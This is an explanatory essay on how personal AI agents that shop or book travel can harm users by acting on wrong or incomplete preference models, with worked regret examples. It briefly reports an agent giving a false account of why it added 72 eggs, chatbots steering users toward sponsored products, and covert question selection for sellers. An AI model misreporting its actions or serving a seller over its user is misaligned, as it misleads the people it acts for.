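# AI agents that decide for users with different preferences: the risk of acting on a wrong or incomplete preference model

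## An agent that decides for people who want different things

A personal AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions for a user and either carries them out or recommends them. It might book a trip, reorder groceries or negotiate the price of a used bicycle. To do this well, it needs an estimate of what its user wants, and users want different things. Economists call users heterogeneous when they rank or weigh the same options differently. An agent that serves millions of people has only a little information about each of them, so its estimate of a given user's preferences will sometimes be wrong and nearly always be incomplete, and the user bears the consequences.

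Recommender systems, the software behind film and product suggestions, already predict people's tastes from their past choices. But as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, each system works within one narrow context. Netflix's, for example, cannot suggest a savings account. An agent built on a language model accepts any statement or request as input and can work across most of a person's affairs, so it has many more occasions to guess what that person wants. It also acts on its guesses. As The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) notes, a user can ignore a poor recommendation, but an assistant that misunderstands can spend the money before the user notices.

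Two agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the US and Canada on September 8, and six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up. A quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on December 2, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI promises in its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that Dots learn "what matters to you", which means estimating the user's preferences, and find ways to help before the user asks.

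Users must still approve every purchase that a Dot or Muse makes for them. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports this rule for Dots, which can check out for US subscribers, and GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports it for Muse. OpenAI expects that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits on spending, category or period, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Even with the current rule, users approve only the last step. They see the items, the total and the card, but may never see the alternatives that the agent discarded.

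### Utility, estimates and regret

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the user prefers. The larger the gap between two hotels' numbers, the more the choice between them matters to the user. Users do not give the agent this function, and most could not write it down if asked. The agent instead has a preference model, which is its estimate of the user's utility function, with or without a statement of how uncertain that estimate is. "This user always wants the cheapest fare" is a preference model with no uncertainty in it. The remembered notes that a language model consults before it shops are also a preference model, although the numbers in them are only implicit.

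An agent that does keep track of its uncertainty spreads probability over several candidate utility functions. Its probabilities before a piece of evidence arrives are the prior, and its probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. In words, a candidate's probability after the evidence is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by the chance that a user with that utility function would have produced that evidence. In symbols, for a candidate utility function u and evidence e:

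P(u | e) = P(e | u) × P(u) / P(e)

Here P(u) is the prior and P(u | e) is the posterior. The denominator P(e) is the sum of P(e | u′) × P(u′) over every candidate u′, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The designer has to supply P(e | u) separately, using a response model, which is an assumption about what people with a given utility function say and choose, including their mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the agent can draw a bad conclusion from good data.

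Damage is measured by regret, which is the utility of the user's best available option minus the utility of the option the agent chose. A given error in the preference model limits how large regret can be. Regret in this sense is not a feeling, so a user who never learns that a better flight existed still incurs the full amount. Because regret depends on the user's true utility function, the agent cannot calculate it when choosing, but it can calculate the regret to expect given its probabilities.

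### Three flights and two travellers

Muse already books travel, though United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking its tickets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Suppose a user asks an agent to book one of three flights. Flight A is cheap but has a long layover, B has one short stop, and C is nonstop. The agent considers two kinds of user, a "saver" and a "time-pressed" traveller, and gives "saver" a probability of 0.7. The table lists each flight's utility to each kind of user, which is its value in dollars after subtracting the fare, compared with not making the trip.

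| Flight | Saver | Time-pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap, long layover | 100 | −150 | 25 |
| B: one short stop | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| C: nonstop | 0 | 160 | 48 |

The last column weighs each traveller's number by the agent's probability for that traveller:

- A: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−150) = 70 − 45 = 25
- B: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 42 + 12 = 54
- C: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 160 = 0 + 48 = 48

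So B scores highest, although the saver would prefer A and the time-pressed traveller would prefer C. An agent that assumed the more likely type would book A, and in three cases out of ten it would leave a time-pressed traveller $150 worse off than if they had stayed at home. Booking B avoids that loss, but the saver gains less than with A.

As a compromise, B always produces some regret, because either type of user would have preferred another flight on the list. The regret is 40 if the user is a saver (100 − 60) and 120 if the user is time-pressed (160 − 40). A would have produced regret of 0 for a saver and 310 for a time-pressed user, and C would have produced 100 and 0. At the agent's probabilities, B's average of 64 is the lowest of the three (A's is 93 and C's is 70), so the agent made no mistake in using what it knew. A developer who finds that users could have done better therefore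 can't conclude from that alone that the agent reasoned badly, because it may just have known too little.

These averages are meaningful only if all six utilities share one unit. Doubling the time-pressed traveller's utilities leaves that traveller's ranking of the flights unchanged, but the expected utilities become −20, 66 and 96, so C now has the highest. The agent therefore needs to know both how each kind of user ranks the options and how strongly they feel, on a scale that allows comparison between users.

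Suppose the user asks "Which of these gets in earliest?" before the agent books, and the response model predicts that 15 percent of savers and 35 percent of time-pressed travellers would ask this. The product for "saver" is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, and for "time-pressed" it is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. Because the products are equal, the posterior probability of "saver" falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The expected utilities become −25 for A, 50 for B and 80 for C, so the agent should book C, the nonstop. The user is still as likely to be a saver as not, but booking C for a saver loses 100 in utility, and booking A or B for a time-pressed traveller loses more.

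### Incomplete models and incomplete preferences

Both travellers in the table care only about money and time. A real user might have a sick parent and a fair chance of cancelling, and so could care more about a refundable ticket than about any layover. The agent can't represent this by adjusting the probability it assigns to "saver", because neither candidate includes refundability. Its preference model is then incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something the user cares about. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of how people convey their preferences to AI agents, describes almost the same case, in which an agent buys a cheaper but nonrefundable ticket. It traces the danger to people's inability to articulate everything they want, which can lead to a bad choice even if the agent has no goals of its own.

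Besides preferences the user never articulated, Shahidi and colleagues count cases in which the user did state a preference and the agent misread it or made up something else. They expect the problem to grow with the number of things a user cares about. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer has views on the commute, the schools, the street, the layout and dozens of other features, and an agent can miss any of them.

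A user has incomplete preferences when she has no ranking between two options, which is different from an agent having an incomplete model of what she prefers. A traveller might have to choose between a flight that gets her home for her son's birthday and one that lets her stay for an old friend's last evening in town, and find that she ranks neither above the other. She isn't indifferent, because a $10 discount on either flight would then settle the choice, and it doesn't. A single utility function cannot represent her preferences, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ordered. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving such a person several utilities and scoring outcomes on each separately, so that some pairs of outcomes stay unranked.

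The same paper objects to how developers collect preference data for training AI systems. Annotators generally have to say which of two responses they prefer, with no option to say they can't compare the two. A rational person forced to choose may give answers that look inconsistent, and a model fitted to those answers will treat the inconsistency as error. The paper therefore calls current alignment procedure flawed from the start. That seems too sweeping for an agent that books flights, since most people can rank a two-hour layover against a nine-hour one. An agent with an incomplete model of a user's preferences should find out more. But if the preferences themselves are incomplete, asking may only produce an answer invented on the spot, and it may be better to leave the choice to the user.

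Language models have not been good at noticing either gap. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models rankings and asked questions that the rankings sometimes did not settle. One test supplied a ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer when neither was better item for item. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it held one item and the other held twenty, and they seldom flagged this as an assumption. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are well behind those of December 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date. When the researchers added "not enough information" to the possible answers for one type of question, Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at spotting unanswerable cases, but Claude began to choose that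 option for questions that did have an answer. An agent tuned this way could ask its user for things the user has already told it.

### Preference errors, execution errors and conflicts of interest

When an agent buys the wrong thing, an error in its preference model is only one possible cause. Shahidi and colleagues write that people will want agents that are "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful", and a purchase can go wrong through a lack of any one of these. Which one was lacking determines what a developer should fix. (Who answers for the bill is a separate, legal question.)

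An agent makes a preference error when it competently carries out a plan that does not suit the user, because it lacks knowledge of what the user wants. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a clear case from an experiment the AI company ran on its own staff. In December 2025 it set up a week-long classified market for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. In interviews of less than ten minutes each, Claude, the company's AI model, asked participants what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they would like their agent to bargain. The answers went into standing instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office chat system without asking the participants for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to hand over the goods. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does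 not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

In Anthropic's marketplace test, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had only an offhand mention of an interest in skiing to go on, according to a company post that ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* quotes. Anthropic found the purchase an uncanny sign of how accurately Claude had modelled the man, and the agent did guess his taste well. But a utility function values outcomes, and the outcome was a second identical board. Even if the agent had his preferences right and was missing only the fact that he owned the board, it valued buying another far too highly. A question about what he already owned would probably have corrected this.

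In an execution error, the agent fails at a task whose aim is clear. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why*, describes an investor, Matt Smith, who gave his agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that there was no such line, the agent conceded that it had added the eggs for no reason. The only evidence is Smith's screenshots, but the error is hard to explain as a mistake about his tastes. A better model of his preferences would not have helped, since he had already listed what he wanted. According to the agent, Smith checked out the cart himself, so a human check did not prevent the error either.

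Such failures are common. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks based on real user requests, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 percent of its attempts. Project Deal also shows that execution can vary while the user's instructions stay the same. In two parallel runs of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so a user satisfaction survey would have missed the loss.

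A conflict of interest arises when the agent serves someone besides its user. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the participants using a search engine that moved sponsored titles up the page, 22.4 percent picked one, compared with 61.2 percent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. The chat format by itself explains little of this difference, because only 26.8 percent picked a sponsored book when the chatbot listed those books first and described them neutrally. Commercial pressure also exists outside the experiment. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, Osmonbekov reports, while OpenAI takes no cut for now, according to Constantin. Better estimates of preferences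 would not resolve this conflict, because knowing more about the user would not make an agent steered by a seller more faithful to the user, and might make it more persuasive.

Deliberate steering can look like an ordinary incomplete preference model from the outside. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform that does not change the final ranking and only chooses which questions its shopping assistant asks. The assistant asks about a feature on which the sponsored product excels. The user answers truthfully and the recommender follows the answer, but the user ends up with a worse product because the assistant never asked about the feature they cared about more. To tell whether the omission was deliberate, an investigator would have to find out why the assistant asked a laptop buyer, for example, about battery life but not weight.

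## How an error in the preference model turns into a bad decision

Before deploying a preference model that lacks an attribute, by accident or by design, a developer will want to know how much the gap could harm users. Errors harm the user only when they change which option the agent ranks first. An agent that undervalues each of the three flights by $50 still books the same one. The developer therefore has to look at which options the errors affect as well as how large they are.

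### A limit on regret

Write u(x) for the user's true utility from option x and û(x) for the agent's estimate of it. Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than e in either direction. Let b be the user's best option and c the option the agent chooses, which is the one with the highest estimate. Regret then splits into three parts:

u(b) − u(c) = [u(b) − û(b)] + [û(b) − û(c)] + [û(c) − u(c)]

The first bracket is how much the agent undervalues the best option, which is at most e. The middle bracket is zero or negative because c has the highest estimate. The last bracket is how much the agent overvalues its own choice, which is also at most e. So regret is at most 2e.

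No smaller limit would hold in general. Suppose flight A is worth 100 to the saver and flight B is worth 60. If the agent undervalues A by 20 and overvalues B by 20, both score 80, and it may book B, which gives a regret of 40. If every error is below 20, the agent always books A. Errors smaller than half the gap between the best option and the runner-up never cause regret, so a developer can use this gap to work out which choices are safe.

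The limit is often far above the actual regret. The agent that booked flight B gave the three flights expected utilities of 25, 54 and 48. For a time-pressed traveller, these estimates are off by 175, 14 and 112. The limit is twice the largest error, or 350, while the actual regret was 120. The largest error did no harm because it was in the estimate for flight A, which the agent did not book and the traveller did not want.

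But e has to cover every option the agent might consider, and developers mostly measure errors on the options people commonly choose. Suppose an agent's estimates are within $15 of the truth for 200 ordinary itineraries, which limits regret to $30. The agent then finds another itinerary, made of two separate tickets with a change of airport at night. The preference model has no term for changing airports and assigns the itinerary a value of $130, although this user would pay $400 to avoid it. If the best ordinary flight is worth $100, the agent books the two-ticket itinerary, and regret is $500.

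Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove an extreme version of this. They take the true utility function and change only the score of the worst option, making it the highest. An agent with this altered function agrees with the user about every other option but still picks the worst one. In their example, an agent controls a railway junction with four settings. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. When the options form a continuous range, no test based on how often the agent and the user disagree can exclude such a function, because the altered region can always be small enough to pass. The proof shows only that these functions exist. Cross and colleagues concede that their function is not a natural one and that they cannot say how likely training is to produce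 anything like it. The odds may be worse in a marketplace than in training, because a seller who discovers what an agent overvalues can write a listing to match.

### The optimizer's curse

Even without strange options, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. If ten hotels are all worth the same to a user, and the agent's estimates are right on average but have random errors, the agent will pick the hotel with the most favorable error. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

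*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option c has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option b, and at most as high a true value. The overestimate of c, û(c) − u(c), is therefore at least as large as that of b, û(b) − u(b). If the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate of b averages zero, so that of c averages zero or more.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options. If all n options have equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average overestimate of the winner is

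n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of a draw below x. Smith and Winkler worked out the values for up to ten options. For 100, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average gap of 5.015 between the highest and lowest draw, and by symmetry the highest draw averages half of that. The last column of the table assumes a typical error of $40 per hotel.

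| Options compared | Overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | With a $40 error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | $34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $130 |

The overestimate is largest when the options' true values are equal. With three options, it falls from 0.85 in that case to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two because of a simulation error, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than the article reported.

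An overestimate disappoints the user, but the user has cause for regret only if another option was better. If the ten hotels really are equally good, the user has lost nothing by the choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how companies pick the winner of an experiment, shows that regret equals the winner's overestimate minus the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The estimate cancels out, so regret depends only on which option the agent picks. In Smith and Winkler's example with options one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time. Every other option is at least one standard deviation worse, so average regret is at least 0.27 standard deviations, or half the overestimate.

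The inflated estimate also causes harm when the agent compares the best-looking option with one whose value it knows. Suppose an agent compares 100 insurance plans with its user's current plan, and none is actually better. With an error of $40 per plan, the best-looking plan will on average seem $100 better, and the agent would pay a $50 switching fee for nothing. Auctions have a similar problem. If several agents bid for the same used bicycle, the one that most overvalues it is likely to win. A review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

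Regret also rises when some estimates are much less certain than others. A reader of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has an accurate label. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels have random errors of up to 19 coins, and the highest label reads 60. Anyone who goes by the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

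The table assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a preference model. An agent that underestimates the value of a user's time will overvalue every flight with a long layover, so a list of 1,000 flights may contain only a handful of independent errors. Smith and Winkler note that positively correlated errors weaken the optimizer's curse. The table's last row therefore overstates the curse for flights, but the shared error still favours flights with long layovers in every search.

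### Correcting the estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior. For normally distributed values and errors, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, give the formula that Meta's researchers start from when they correct the results of product tests:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = τ / (τ + σ²)

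Here τ is the variance of true values around the prior mean, and σ² is the variance of the error. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly.

Suppose hotels are worth $50 to a user on average, with a standard deviation of $30, so τ is 900. The agent knows little about one hotel and values it at $150, with an error of $40. The weight w is 900 / 2,500 = 0.36, and the corrected estimate is 0.36 × 150 + 0.64 × 50 = $86. The agent knows more about a second hotel, which it values at $110, with an error of $15. For this hotel, w is 900 / 1,125 = 0.8, and the corrected estimate is $98. The agent should now book the second hotel.

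If both errors had been the same size, w would have been the same for both hotels and their order would not have changed. Shrinkage would then have given the user a more accurate forecast without changing regret. In simulations with equally noisy options, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimates worked best when the only aim was to pick the right option, even though other methods forecast its value better.

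The correction works on average only if true values are distributed as the prior assumes and the agent knows how large its errors are. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where these distributions should come from. A developer could estimate them from a pooled model of many users, but the correction would then introduce errors for users with unusual tastes. For example, an agent that has correctly learned that someone loves remote hostels would mark those hostels down because most people don't love them.

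Mudd and colleagues partly address this by letting the prior widen for extreme estimates. With the variances of the poorly known hotel, a fixed prior lowers an estimate $1,000 above the average by $640, while theirs lowers it by about $6. Such a small correction makes sense for Meta's experiments, where researchers can calculate the sampling error. A shopping agent usually cannot, and if it estimates that a hotel is $1,000 better than average, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

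They also show that the posterior needs no further correction for selection when each option is a fresh draw from the prior. It does need correction when someone tests the same proposal many times and keeps only the favourable results. An agent would make this mistake if it asked a language model to rate one hotel five times and kept only the highest rating.

### When the model leaves out an attribute

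Shrinkage deals with errors that are as likely to be positive as negative. When a preference model ignores an attribute the user values, its errors are lopsided because it overvalues the options that provide less of that attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens as an agent optimizes such a model harder.

In one formal model, L attributes describe a state of the world, and the user wants more of each. The agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent changes the state step by step until it can't increase its own objective any further.

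If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the preference model omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could still lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the model includes. A fare-minimizing agent makes this trade on a small scale whenever it buys a nonrefundable ticket to save a few dollars.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which ending at the floor is a disaster. It concerns the set of feasible states that give the user at least a given level of utility. If this set is compact (closed and bounded in every direction) for every level, however low, then every incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Loosely, the condition is that any sufficiently extreme change is either impossible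 or bad for the user. It is met, for example, when utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero.

A small example meets these conditions. A trip has two attributes, savings x and rest y, which compete for the same resources, so x + y cannot exceed 0. The user's utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, but the agent counts only savings. The agent starts at x = −2 and y = 2, where utility is −4.25. As it raises x to 0, y falls to 0 and utility rises to its maximum of −2. Utility is back to −4.25 at x = 2, and falls to about −32 at x = 5 and about −1,024 at x = 10. A developer who watched only the first few steps would have seen the user's utility and the agent's objective rise together.

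Utility also rises and then falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they give the system only the first two, which are easier to measure. Utility eventually turns negative whichever two of the four attributes they choose.

A shopping agent with a finite catalogue and a spending limit can do only limited harm to its user, because the worst it can do is buy the worst item within that limit. The theorem is more useful as a warning about giving agents larger catalogues and more authority, since both make the worst possible outcome worse.

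One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. Any gain in the agent's objective is then a gain for the user, as long as the objective values the mentioned attributes correctly at the current level of the others. This is difficult because the agent has no list of the things it must avoid disturbing. For repeat purchases, it can approximate the remedy by copying the last purchase in every respect the user hasn't mentioned. For example, if the last ticket was refundable, the agent buys a refundable one again.

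The other remedy is to let the user regularly revise the objective or switch the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because an agent could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the user reacts. Against such an agent, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the agent sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its objective requires. The user can then list the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, let the agent make a small change, and revise the list. Each round leaves the user better off, until the most important omitted attribute matters as much as the listed ones. If the agent also holds unmentioned attributes fixed, and the user lists the most and least important attributes each time, the process converges on the best possible state.

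These guarantees require the agent to change things more slowly than the user reacts. Adjusting a weekly grocery order fits this fairly well, but buying a nonrefundable ticket doesn't, because the whole change happens in one step.

### The right attributes in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues show that an agent can decide badly even with a complete list of the attributes the user cares about. Their agent wants more of everything the user wants more of, but may trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. An option is undominated if no other option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. When the feasible range is bounded, every undominated option is the favourite of some such agent, so the worst case for the user is the undominated option they like least. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction,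 as the owners do, but still serves as many meals as possible, whether or not anyone enjoys them.

The three flights work the same way. Someone who knows only that travellers like low fares and short journeys cannot rule out any of them, since A is cheapest, C is fastest and B lies in between on both. An agent with the wrong exchange rate between money and time could book A for the time-pressed traveller, who values it at −150. Before deployment, a developer can list the undominated options and find the worst one for each kind of user. A complete list of attributes gives some protection, because the agent would never book a fourth flight with A's fare and a longer layover.

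### How far a wider search can make up for a poor model

An agent can examine thousands of options, while its user has the patience for only a few. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) asks whether this advantage can outweigh the agent's errors. Her main example is a dating platform where AI representations of people, called clones, meet on their behalf, but she intends her model to also cover hiring and buying a home.

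A person is a point with k coordinates, one for each attribute. The user sits at the origin, and candidates are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 around her. She wants the candidate closest to her. If she meets m people herself, she observes the distances exactly and picks the nearest. On the platform, a clone represents each person. The clone's position is the person's true position plus independent normal noise of variance σ² on every attribute. The platform matches her with the candidate whose clone is closest to her own.

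Liang's first theorem is that meeting some finite number of people in person gives a better expected match than the platform does, however many candidates it searches. With enough candidates, the platform will find a clone that coincides with the user's. But two clones can coincide because noise has cancelled out a real difference between the two people, so the expected distance between them stays above zero. The expected distance to the nearest of m people met in person keeps falling as m grows. With one attribute, it is 1/(m + 1), and if σ is 0.05, 17 meetings are enough to beat an unlimited platform. The same formula gives 8 meetings when σ is 0.1, so unlimited search helps a user much less when the AI knows them half as well.

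The second theorem is that two meetings suffice when the number of attributes is large enough. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, so almost every candidate is about equally far from the user. A random candidate's expected distance is k/(k + 1). Meeting a second person reduces it by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), or roughly 1/(2k). The advantage of a perfect clone match over a random candidate shrinks faster than 1/k, and so it eventually falls behind. Liang simulated a platform with 10,000 candidates and a noise variance of 0.05:

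| Attributes | Random candidate | Best clone match of 10,000 | Better of two meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.3664 | 0.8675 |
| 50 | 0.9804 | 0.9126 | 0.9709 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9818 | 0.9849 |
| 150 | 0.9934 | 0.9903 | 0.9902 |

The numbers are distances, so lower is better. Two meetings start to do better than the platform at about 150 attributes, by 0.0001, but at that point neither method does much better than chance. With 10 attributes, which is closer to the number that matter when choosing a flight, the platform does much better than two meetings.

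The second theorem also depends on how the model adds attributes. Liang keeps all candidates inside a ball of radius 1 however many attributes she adds, so people differ less and less on each one. The variance of a single attribute is 1/(k + 2), which is 0.083 with 10 attributes and 0.0066 with 150, while the noise stays at 0.05. Products are different, since room prices do not move closer together when a hotel site adds a field for breakfast. If 150 independent, normally distributed attributes each kept a variance of 1, the best clone match among 10,000 would be about 19 percent closer than a random candidate, and the better of two meetings only about 3 percent closer. Liang correctly argues that distances bunch together in high dimensions under many distributions, but the platform still finds a closer match than the two meetings do in this version.

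Liang's assumption of independent noise limits the result less. A flight listing states the fare and the layover exactly, so most of the error is in the agent's model of the user, and the same error applies to every flight. But Liang shows that both theorems still hold if the user's clone has one fixed error throughout. Such an agent searches efficiently for the best flight for someone with slightly different preferences. The model's utility function fits less well, because most buyers have no ideal fare below which a cheaper ticket would be worse, and they care about some attributes far more than others. Liang leaves unequal weights to later work. If a few attributes dominate, the problem resembles the first row of the table more than the last.

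The platform also cannot ask the user anything. Liang considers letting it draw up a shortlist of people for the user to meet, and conjectures that with very many attributes the shortlist would be little better than a random selection. With few attributes the clones are informative, so a shortlist should help, and many people already shop this way. She also proves that, for any fixed number of attributes, the expected distance on an unlimited platform falls to zero as the noise falls to zero. Adding candidates can help only up to a point, while improving the model of the user continues to help, which is a reason to work on asking questions before adding more shops to the search.

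An agent's errors also affect the people or products it chooses among. Liang compares two otherwise identical groups of candidates, a "data-rich" group with accurate clones and a "data-poor" group with noisier ones. With a large pool, the platform chooses someone data-rich more than half the time, and that share approaches 100 percent as the number of attributes or the gap in accuracy grows. Noise hurts candidates in this model because the platform looks for the clone closest to an ideal, and errors on many attributes mostly push a clone away from it. Under the optimizer's curse, noise helps an option, because the agent looks for the highest score and a lucky error can raise it. A small hotel with a sparse listing could therefore gain or lose from an agent's ignorance, depending on how the agent scores it. In Liang's model, the user benefits from the bias because a close match with an accurate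 clone is more likely to be a real one, but the data-poor candidates are worse off.

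## Choosing a starting model for a new user

An agent needs a preference model before a new user has told it anything, so the deployer has to choose one in advance. The simplest choice is one model for everyone. The deployer can also use a separate model for each group of users, start everyone from a shared prior and adjust it for each person as their data come in, or have a language model infer a profile from the information it already has about the user.

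### One model for everyone, or one per group

When 70 percent of users are savers, as before, an agent with a single model books flight B for everybody, with a regret of 40 for savers and 120 for time-pressed users. When 90 percent are savers, the expected utilities are 75 for A, 58 for B and 16 for C, so the agent books A. Savers then have no regret, but the regret for each time-pressed user rises from 120 to 310. Because average regret falls from 64 to 31, a developer who watched only the average would think the agent had improved, even though time-pressed users are worse off.

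B is the best single choice only while savers make up between about 67 and 83 percent of users. An advertising campaign that attracted more savers could therefore switch everyone to A, including time-pressed users whose tastes had not changed.

Using a separate starting model for each group of users can reduce average regret. Suppose the deployer can divide its users into two equal groups, one with 90 percent savers and the other with 50 percent. The agent books A for the first group and C for the second. Average regret drops from 64 to 40.5, and 70 percent of users get their favourite flight, which nobody did under the single model. But grouping makes things worse for users whose preferences don't match their group's model. Time-pressed users in the first group lose 310 instead of 120, and savers in the second lose 100 instead of 40.

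Grouping users also requires a characteristic that predicts what they want, and demographics may not be one. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested whether a language model could better predict where someone would go next if given their age, gender, occupation and income. These details changed the model's rankings but produced no detectable gain in accuracy, while each additional day of movement history helped. The result suggests grouping people by past bookings before trying age or income, although travel within a city differs from shopping.

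### What a pooled fit learns

The flight example assumes that the deployer knows every utility. In practice, developers often show people two options at a time, record which one they choose, and fit a single utility function û to everyone's choices. The usual response model, called Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that someone chooses a over b as

exp(û(a)) / (exp(û(a)) + exp(û(b)))

Fitting one preference model to all the choices treats them as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them. If users who want to save money choose A and users who are short on time choose C, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

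*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a model fitted to people's pooled choices ranks options by Borda count, a score from voting theory that measures the average probability that people prefer an option to another one. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and every pair of options is compared equally often.

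With 70 percent savers, the three flights score as follows:

| Flight | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 25 |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 54 |
| C | 30% | 30% | – | 30% | 48 |

The pooled fit ranks A first, although A has the lowest expected utility. A's average regret is 93, compared with 64 for B. The fit ranks A first as soon as savers are a majority, but A has the highest expected utility only when savers make up more than 83 percent.

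The ranking also depends on which other flights are in the comparisons. Suppose the airline adds two flights that everyone considers slightly worse than B. A still wins 70 percent of its comparisons, but B now wins 75 percent and moves into first place. A seller could exploit this by listing slightly worse versions of its own product.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Poorer students then lose information they may need to afford college, for the sake of a small convenience to the majority.

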